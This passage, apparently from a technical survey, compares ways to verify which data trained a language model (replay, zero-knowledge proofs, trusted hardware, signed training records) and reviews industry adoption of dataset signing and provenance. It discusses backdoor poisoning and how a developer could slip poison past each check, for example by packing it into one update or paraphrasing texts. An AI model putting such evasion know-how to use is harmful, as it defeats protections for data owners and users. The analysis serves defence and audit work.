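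Measuring how much computation a developer used offers an indirect test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions "compute accounting" as a way to support claims that something did not happen. If the declared training accounts for all the work the developer's chips did, the developer had no capacity left to train on anything else. This test might reveal training on a second large dataset, but no meter is likely to be precise enough to detect 250 poisoned documents.

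Better evidence has to come from the training run itself. There are four main ways to get it.

| Method | Evidence that the developer used the data | Evidence that it used nothing else | Whom outsiders must trust | What the developer reveals | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying parts of the training | Good, but statistical | Exposes large additions only | The auditor who replays it | Data, weights and code, to the auditor | 1 billion parameters |
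| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Proof for every step covered | Proof for every step covered, but not for the starting weights | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Usually the training procedure | 13 billion parameters, one fine-tuning step at a time |
| Trusted execution environment | A signed hardware report | The same report, if the program reads only the listed files | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program | The program's digest, and its code to a reviewer | Small fine-tuning runs in the Atlas prototype |
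| Training Witnesses | A signed record with random checks | The same record, which is more likely to expose many additions than a few | The makers of the recording program | Weights and hashes of the data, or the data itself | 2 billion parameters |

### Replaying parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and hardware noise would make the weights slightly different. The paper's method repeats only parts of the run.

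1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the digests into a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised some of the data that came just before it.
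5. The verifier retrains a few segments, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights, allowing for noise.

With H as the hash function and *r* as a number that the developer picks, the seed is

seed = H(H(item 1) ‖ H(item 2) ‖ … ‖ H(item *n*) ‖ *r*)

The seed makes it hard to fabricate an innocent-looking training history for a finished model. A developer who could choose the order of the examples, or write new ones during training, could steer the weights towards a target. Under this scheme, changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which produces an unrelated order.

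The memorisation test relies on a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. For a given checkpoint,

memorisation of a text = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this text

This value tends to jump just after the model trains on the text and then fade. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the test takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retrained segments.

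Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and on public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The tests detected made-up checkpoints, segments in which the developer had skipped some of the data, and false histories that combined two training runs.

Added data was harder to find. The memorisation test missed it because the verifier didn't know which texts to test. Retraining the affected segment revealed it, even when the undeclared text made up only 5% of the segment. But each GPT-2 segment held about 492 million tokens, so 5% is nearly 25 million, almost 60 times the length of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect small additions such as backdoors. It also can't be used for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is created during training.

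The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar setup in which devices on the network cables record traffic during the run, and machines with no outside connection later check random samples of it.

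### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined a version for training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), such a proof shows that a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

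The developer first publishes short commitments, such as Merkle roots, to the dataset and the starting weights. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiplications and additions, and functions that don't fit this form become lookups in a table. The developer's software generates a proof that the developer has values that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments. The verifier checks the proof at random points, where a false proof would almost certainly fail.

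Proofs that cover every training step support both claims, because every change in the weights has to come from the committed data. Under the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer skips an update, changes a setting or swaps in a sample that the agreed data policy forbids. Outsiders see only digests, quotas and whether the training followed the policy.

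The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though this type of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At the higher figure, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU. Another system on the list needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and verification takes less than 0.2 seconds. Proving the training of all of a model's weights takes more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training iteration of VGG-11, an older image-recognition model.

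Proofs of fine-tuning also don't cover what the base model learned earlier, so every fine-tuning step can have a valid proof even if the base model contains a backdoor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof system has to encode the training procedure. The developer therefore can't keep that procedure entirely secret, though many developers treat it as a trade secret.

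Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving how well the finished model predicts chosen texts, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. The training data plays no part in the proof. An auditor could use the proof to show that a model predicts a certain article suspiciously well, but that is only a hint that the article was in the training data.

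*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, which would prove a random sample of steps from a leading model's training. It combines commitments to the data with independent recordings of the traffic between machines. Without the recordings, a developer could fabricate a consistent history of training that never took place. The design would also check the arithmetic that GPUs perform, whereas earlier systems prove a fixed-point approximation of it.

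Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the extra cost comes from making the processors give identical results every time. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years, and nobody has measured the performance of the complete system. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only part of the network for each token. Many leading models depend on both.

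### Training on trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, like those Atlas uses, can sign a report that links the digests of the data, the training program and the finished model. If the program reads only the listed files, the report supports both claims, and the data can stay private. Xia and colleagues describe this method as fast but say it requires trusting the hardware vendor and the environment's design.

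The report must also cover every machine that can change the weights, possibly thousands of processors in a large run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make the hardware, which is a serious problem for an agreement between countries that distrust each other's suppliers. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years.

### Training Witnesses

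In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer do the replaying during training, so the outsider's check takes little computation. They assume the developer is dishonest and controls the computer. A recording program runs alongside training and adds a signed record to a chain at each update to the weights.

1. Before the update, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser's state (figures that the training method carries over between updates).
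2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It derives a random number from these records, which decides whether to check the update. The developer can't predict the choice. In the tests, the program checked 1% of updates.
4. For a chosen update, it repeats the calculation with the declared data and code and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once and includes a digest of the previous record.

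Without retraining the model, the outsider later verifies the signatures, the links between records and the results of the random checks, and confirms that the released model's fingerprint is in the chain.

The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the much smaller result, which makes fingerprinting the weights fast. Some changes to the weights cancel out in this multiplication, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must affect many weights, which makes a random check more likely to find it. The program also measures the size of the training code, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

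Suppose the developer slips undeclared text into *k* updates. Each has a 1% chance of being checked, so

chance of escaping ≈ 0.99^*k*

If the developer spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates, the chance of escaping detection is about 8%, and for 1,000 updates it is about 0.004%. If all 250 documents go into one update, the chance is 99%. They would fit in one update, because they total 420,000 tokens and even the GPT-2 batches in Choi and colleagues' experiment held about 492,000. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the data, so it is unclear whether a backdoor learned in a single update would survive the rest of training. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poison, but they distributed the attacks evenly over the run.

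The proven guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state unchanged. In the worst case, the fingerprint misses the edit, and each check then compares only one randomly chosen weight. When Liu and Sharma tried to design such an edit for a model with 100 million parameters, the fingerprint still detected the changes.

Recording made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. The outsider's check ran on a single CPU core and needed a constant amount of memory, because the program can read the certificate as a stream. The time needed for the check grows in proportion to the length of the training run. The certificate is large because it holds a hash for nearly every token. At eight bytes each, the hashes for a run of 260 billion tokens would take up about two terabytes.

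These hashes can be used to check whether the training data included a particular passage. Each covers a short window of consecutive tokens, 32 in the published example. A newspaper can hash every window of an article and search the certificate for matches. If it finds none and the certificate is sound, the declared data did not contain the article in that form. When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders can use the method to confirm that certain test questions were not in the training data. Confirming the whole training set also requires access to the data. People who can use a model only through a company's online service can't confirm either.

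The hashes could expose some of the training data. Neighbouring windows differ by only one token at each end, and the hash is a simple sum. Anyone who knows the formula could combine the hashes of two neighbouring windows into an equation with only two unknown tokens, and probably solve it by trying every token in the vocabulary. A developer with confidential data would therefore need to keep the hashes private or change the formula.

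The weakest point is probably the recording program, which a dishonest developer would run on their own computer. In the theoretical version, the program would supply a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The working version saves time by relying instead on scrambled code that should make its secret keys hard to extract. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. They also assume that the starting weights contain no hidden information.

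### Text that is almost the same

Shen and colleagues object that cryptographic methods depend on exact matches. If an article in the corpus differs from the newspaper's copy by one comma, the two have different digests. A developer could also have a language model paraphrase or translate the article, train on the result and truthfully report that the original's digest isn't in the data. They conclude that cryptography may be useful mainly for information that has only one form, such as metadata and the times of training runs.

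The objection is strong against searches for a particular work but much weaker against checking whether the developer used a particular corpus. That check should require an exact match, because a tolerance for small differences would let the developer add poisoned text. An auditor could also use exact commitments to confirm that they had received the real training data, then search it for paraphrases and translations with whatever tools worked best. This requires access to the data, so it doesn't help a newspaper that has only the digests.

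Hashing short windows partly solves the problem. An article of 1,000 tokens has 969 windows of 32 tokens, and changing one token affects at most 32 of them, so at least 937 would still match. But changing every 32nd token, 31 in all, would leave no matches. Translating the article would also avoid detection. Shorter windows would be harder to evade but would produce more false matches, since many unrelated texts share common phrases.

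Copyright owners could instead insert "canaries", which Shen and colleagues discuss, into their texts before a model is trained. These are unique passages that an owner can later test whether the model recognises. A canary can show that a developer used a text even if the developer publishes no commitments. But a developer who rewrites the text may remove the canary, and a model's failure to recognise a canary doesn't show that the developer left the text out.

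Even with a perfect search tool, people would sometimes still disagree about whether a summary, a translation or a long quotation counts as use of the original, which is a question of law or contract.

### Recording deliveries on a blockchain

Oda (2026), in *Attestream*, tries to make buyers report how they use data. The scheme is for companies that sell data in regular instalments, such as daily readings from industrial equipment. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, holds four kinds of record:

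- the seller's preparation of a dataset
- its delivery to a buyer, with both parties' signatures
- the buyer's creation of a model from it
- the buyer's transfer of that model to somebody else

If the buyer doesn't register a model within an agreed period, such as a day, the ledger's program blocks the next delivery. A full cycle of four records costs about 13 cents on a low-cost blockchain.

The delivery record is strong evidence that the buyer received a file with a particular digest, since the buyer signed for it. The model record shows only that the buyer registered a digest and claimed it belonged to a model trained on the data. Oda acknowledges that a buyer who isn't using the data could register meaningless digests to keep the deliveries coming, at a cost of less than four cents each at the prices he assumes. The record also can't show that the buyer used no other data. He therefore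 calls the scheme an incentive, not a proof of training, and suggests adding a cryptographic proof of training later.

To trace leaks, the seller gives each buyer a slightly different copy of the data, for example by shifting map coordinates by a few dozen metres. Two buyers who train on the same day's data will so have different digests for it, and a program comparing their models' records would need the seller's preparation record to match both digests to the same source.

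### Undeclared and declared poison

Suppose an employee of model A's developer adds 250 poisoned documents to the university's corpus just before training. A complete zero-knowledge proof would fail because the documents are not in the committed data, and a training witness would probably expose them if they were spread over many updates. But if the documents were already in the university's crawl, they would be part of the declared corpus and every check would pass. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) explains that such a check guarantees only that the developer used the stated data, and that it can't reliably detect attacks by itself.

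A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer keep its dataset secret, which can make poison in the declared data harder to find because outside researchers can't search for suspicious documents. The developer could also prove that every document had passed a stated filter, but this would not help with poison that the filter misses.

The methods become more useful once someone has identified the poisoned pages. In the earlier recall example, outsiders relied on the provenance published for models A and B. With a proof of training, A's developer could not plausibly deny using the 140 pages. A training witness could show that B's data contained none of them, although a search for the pages would miss a reworded copy.

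## How far has industry adopted these tools for data?

Outsiders can use a proof of training only if someone has published a commitment to the data, and few publishers seem to have done so. Security tools usually spread in four stages: a standard exists, a working tool implements it, producers use the tool, and consumers reject artifacts that fail the check. Only the fourth stage stops attacks, because a signature that nobody checks can't keep a poisoned file out of a training run. A few large companies have reached the third stage with model signing, but dataset signing has hardly got past the second.

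| | Standard | Tool | Producers use it | Consumers enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | OMS, June 2025 | Version 1.0, April 2025 | A few large publishers, the first from March 2025 | Mostly by hand in 2026 |
| Dataset signing | OMS may cover datasets | The same tool, without dataset features as of October 2025 | A few small projects in 2026 | One small search program |
| Provenance for data pipelines | SLSA's general format, since 2021 | Research prototypes, 2025 and 2026 | Planned at Google in 2024 | Proposed designs only |
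| Dataset bills of materials | CycloneDX, 2023; SPDX, 2024 | Generators that collect what a model's web page discloses | Slow in 2024, with no good count since | None apparent |

### Signed models

NVIDIA claims in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The specification came out three months later, so NVIDIA presumably began with an early version. It signs each model just before publication, and the catalogue displays a "Signed" badge. Its example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published the files, but can't show that they match what Meta released.

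To check a model, a user downloads the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and runs the OMS tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user downloads the certificate from the catalogue's own web service, so the check would give no protection against an intruder who controlled the catalogue.

IBM signs its Granite language models, but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it. IBM describes the signatures as a service for "security-conscious users", who have to run the verification command themselves.

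The evidence is weaker for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first says that Kaggle has integrated OMS, but later describes the work as a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, model authors uploaded files as usual, and Kaggle confirmed the author's account to Sigstore, signed the model during the upload, checked the signature and displayed the result. OpenSSF suggests that sites hosting datasets could use the same method.

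The fourth stage is mostly missing even for models. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) describes adoption by producers as "real", with NVIDIA as the example, but says that checks at serving time remain manual. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, an open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. When KServe loads a model from ordinary cloud storage, it downloads and runs the files without verifying them, so if an attacker has replaced the weights, KServe will serve the replacement.

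Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe start a model only if its files match an expected digest or have a signature from an approved identity. The project was still reviewing the proposal when he wrote. An add-on from Sigstore, which Red Hat also distributes, can already run an OMS check before a model starts, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled.

In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. A training team could likewise hash each shard of the university's corpus while copying it to the training cluster, to avoid reading all 100 terabytes a second time.

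### Signed datasets

In April 2025, Google and Sigstore described dataset signing as a later extension, and Sigstore also described trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as future work. The OMS format, released that June, can cover datasets. It also has a place reserved for custom fields, which might hold a crawl date or a licence, but OpenSSF (2025) described support for these fields as still to come.

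Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, so it is the obvious place to look for signed ones. Its *Signing commits with GPG* describes an older signing method in which contributors create and manage their own keys and use them to sign each change to a repository. This method can protect datasets as well as models because the repository records a digest of each large file. But Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that people seldom used it, probably because managing keys is a chore and signing slows down uploads.

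In June 2026, Hugging Face announced that jobs on GitHub or GitLab could publish files by proving their identity instead of using a stored password (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The company modelled this on PyPI and on npm, the main download site for JavaScript packages, where the same proof of identity also makes it easy to produce a signed attestation. Hugging Face's announcement describes only the upload, so the change may give dataset publishers a safer login but no signature for their files.

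A few small projects do sign data. For example, Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed* dataset is tagged "sigstore-signed" on Hugging Face. Judging by its name, it repackages WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text that other researchers released in 2016. As with NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1, the signature can't show that the data matches the original. WikiText-103 is also tiny by current standards, about 1/2,500 the size of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The signed version had no likes on Hugging Face by mid-2026.

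The museum at San Francisco's airport signs the vector embeddings it publishes, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent items. *Asserting claims* (cope, 2026) explains that people can't usefully spot-check these numbers, so a malicious or accidental change could go unnoticed. Tokenised shards of training data have the same weakness.

Only one of these small examples clearly reaches the fourth stage. The *priorart package index* is a set of signed search files on Hugging Face, and the program that uses them checks the manifest's signature against a fixed GitHub identity before opening any file. This is easy to arrange when the same project publishes the data and writes the program that reads it. However, the files are not training data, and Hugging Face counted 21 downloads in a month.

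No large public training corpus appears to carry a signature that users can verify. An obscure signed corpus may exist, but the publisher of a widely used one would probably announce the signature, since users can't check a signature they don't know about.

### What Google records about its own data

Public releases don't show what companies do internally, so a developer could sign every dataset it owns without outsiders knowing. Google's April 2024 white paper gives some idea of one leading developer's practice, although it is more than two years old.

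Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Google's internal catalogue records a SHA-256 digest for each dataset, along with its owner, format, location and dates. Every version also has a unique identifier that training programs can use to load the data, which lets Google trace a job back to the exact version it used. These records help find models trained on bad data. But the digests are unsigned, so an insider who could edit the catalogue could hide a change to the data.

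Google was further ahead with models than with datasets. It was "in the process" of adopting signed SLSA provenance, which would tie each model to the account that trained it, so that an insider couldn't replace the weights unnoticed. It planned to offer dataset signing to reduce the opportunities for poisoning, but Chaudhuri and colleagues noted that the industry had yet to agree on whether datasets should be signed.

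They found provenance hard to add to existing training systems, and considered three ways to collect it:

- Google could add logging to the software libraries that read and write data, but would miss programs that reach the data by another route.
- It could search the storage system's logs, which cover every file access, but would then struggle to work out which model each access belonged to.
- It could run each job in a sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs, but every team would have to move its work there.

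The sandbox would have caught the missing inputs that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found in public data projects. It also requires the most work from the teams.

Google's experience with ordinary software suggests that automation does more than persuasion to increase adoption. Its hosted build service signs provenance by default, so thousands of teams can meet the company's rules without learning how the signatures work. That system took about a decade to develop, and data teams are harder to bring into it because they often work in improvised steps across several systems.

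Google's April 2025 statement was about the public signing tool, so the company may have moved faster internally. Elsewhere, signed records of data pipelines seem uncommon. Tan and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 position paper that claims about the history of data and code are "rarely cryptographically bound" to the artifacts they describe, but they didn't measure how rarely.

### Counting bills of materials

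Standard fields for dataset bills of materials predate OMS. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (November 2024) acknowledged that adoption of AI bills of materials had been slow and that many were incomplete or inaccurate. It attributed this to the complexity of AI systems and developers' lack of knowledge.

The largest recent measurement is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026). They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million on Hugging Face, then used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials from each model's public information.

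| Item | Share of the generated bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Basic identification, such as name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Information about training | 0% |
| Use of sensitive personal information | 0% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The researchers generated every bill themselves, so these figures measure how much the models' publishers disclose, not how many of them publish bills. The 39.35% could include publishers that are unaware of CycloneDX. Many model pages include some information about training, so the zeros across nearly 98,000 bills probably reflect what the tool can extract. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's method may influence which fields appear.

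Among models that cite a research paper, 64.93% named a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the rest. This may be because researchers are more used to listing their sources. Erfan and colleagues did not count dataset digests, and there appears to be no published count of how many public AI bills of materials include one.

Almost every bill had text in the description field, but in all except 211 that text was only a placeholder. An automated check that tested only whether the field was filled would have accepted nearly every bill.

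Public bills of materials are scarce for ordinary software too. *Wild SBOMs* (2025) presents 78,612 different bills found in public code. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that building this collection involved processing more than 94 million source repositories, which works out to fewer than one bill per 1,000. The true rate of use is probably higher, because companies often send bills to customers without storing them beside the source code.

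### How software compares

Linux distributions have gone furthest. Nesbitt writes in his October 2026 survey of package sites that they have signed their packages for decades. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source code that approved contributors upload, then sign them. The installation programs accept only packages that the distribution built. As with the small search project on Hugging Face, one organisation controls both the signing and the checking.

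Dataset sites are more like npm and PyPI, which accept uploads from almost anyone and have adopted attestations only recently.

| Site | First support for attestations | When they became automatic |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | April 2023, as an option | July 2025, for projects that use the password-free login |
| PyPI (Python) | November 2024 | The standard GitHub upload tool now creates them for projects that use the password-free login |
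| RubyGems (Ruby) | November 2024 | Developers added this in April 2026, for uploads from GitHub |

Dataset signing isn't unusually late compared with npm, which took more than two years to turn an optional feature into a default. The OMS tool's first stable release is only 20 months old.

The attestations also differ in what they prove. Nesbitt found that a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, had an attestation of who uploaded it but not of how it was built. A dataset site that copied PyPI's approach could therefore report that a corpus "has an attestation" even if nobody had recorded the filter or its settings.

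Signatures on commits (saved changes to code) show how much a default can achieve. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33.27% of commits in a much smaller sample. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website. Without those commits and the ones made by bots, the share was 9.65%. About 87% of the valid signatures in the sample were on commits from the website or from bots.

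Users also have to understand the security information they are shown. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports, from interviews and observations, that less experienced people struggled to interpret technical security details and that most users put a package's usefulness ahead of its security. PyPI responded in November 2026 with redesigned pages and a separate security tab. Most work on attestations for data is not yet advanced enough to need such a page.

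### Why uptake has been slow

The time people must spend on these tools, especially on provenance and bills of materials, explains their limited adoption better than the computing required, since a publisher has to hash a corpus only once per release.

*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,523 discussions of SLSA problems from 2021 to 2023 in 233 software projects on GitHub. The researchers sorted the discussions into topics with a program and read 179 of them closely.

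| Obstacle | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Complex implementation, including how to generate provenance | 901 |
| Unclear terms and documentation | 357 |
| Limited feasibility, including verification and two-person review | 219 |
| Doubts about whether SLSA was relevant | 46 |

One developer had got a setup working by guesswork but couldn't tell how to refer to the finished artifact. Others worried that provenance might expose usernames and login details. Because Tamanna and colleagues studied projects that were already interested in SLSA, the 46 doubts about relevance probably understate how many developers see no need for it. The discussions also predate the automatic attestations on npm and PyPI, which remove some of this work. A data team would still have to do most of it, because no equally convenient service exists for a filter that runs on 200 machines.

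Model publishers have similar complaints about bills of materials. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. One publisher compared tracking every data source to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". Among the publishers, 60% expected resistance to a rule requiring SPDX's AI profile, compared with 35% of the users. No publisher chose tools for generating AI bills of materials as a helpful improvement.

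The users wanted some of the same information in a simpler form. Their top choices were a mandatory template for model descriptions and a rule requiring publishers to disclose what they built on. So there is some demand for facts about training data, but little enthusiasm for the formats designed to record them. Only 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and companies with private models may have different priorities. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that the main task is collecting the information, since a generator can't include unrecorded facts.

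Public corpora probably lack signatures because signing isn't the default. A publisher can sign a finished corpus without knowing where every page came from, and the OMS tool has been able to sign any folder of files since its first release. If Hugging Face signed datasets during upload, as the Kaggle prototype did for models, publishers would have nothing new to learn. Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggested that sites offer to sign an artifact just before upload rather than reject unsigned ones.

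Secrecy is a poor explanation for limited adoption with public corpora, since anyone can read them. It matters more for private corpora, although *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that a bill of materials refer to sensitive data by identifiers and cryptographic links instead of including the data. A digest of a private corpus reveals almost nothing to competitors, but a useful provenance statement names the sources and the filter's settings, which a developer may regard as valuable secrets.

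Those details could also create legal trouble. California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws are meant to help copyright holders and privacy advocates check whether companies have respected their interests. A developer can write a summary without including any digests. If it signed a list of exact files and one turned out to be a collection of pirated books, the signature would make its use of the collection hard to deny.

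Even an honest publisher may hesitate to sign a statement about licences because, as Nierbeck and Goodyear observe, the available information may be wrong or impossible to verify. It is difficult to tell how much this fear matters in practice, because companies rarely disclose that they kept poor records on a lawyer's advice, and the same fear could lead a cautious company to keep better records in case it has to defend itself. It is also no reason to avoid an OMS signature, which makes no claim about licences.

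Demand for all of these tools is weak. Nesbitt admits that on an ordinary day signing adds a little computation, some configuration, and "not much else you can see". It proves useful only when someone compromises a server or swaps a file. SolarWinds and many later attacks have given software companies a reason to adopt such tools, but no public case shows a signature keeping poisoned data out of a model.

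Datasets also have fewer users who could verify them than models do. People who run an open model download its weights and could verify them, but most never download the training corpus. A company that buys access to a chatbot receives neither the weights nor the corpus. It could require its supplier to verify the training data, but it would have to write that requirement into its contract, because the G7's list of elements for AI bills of materials is voluntary.
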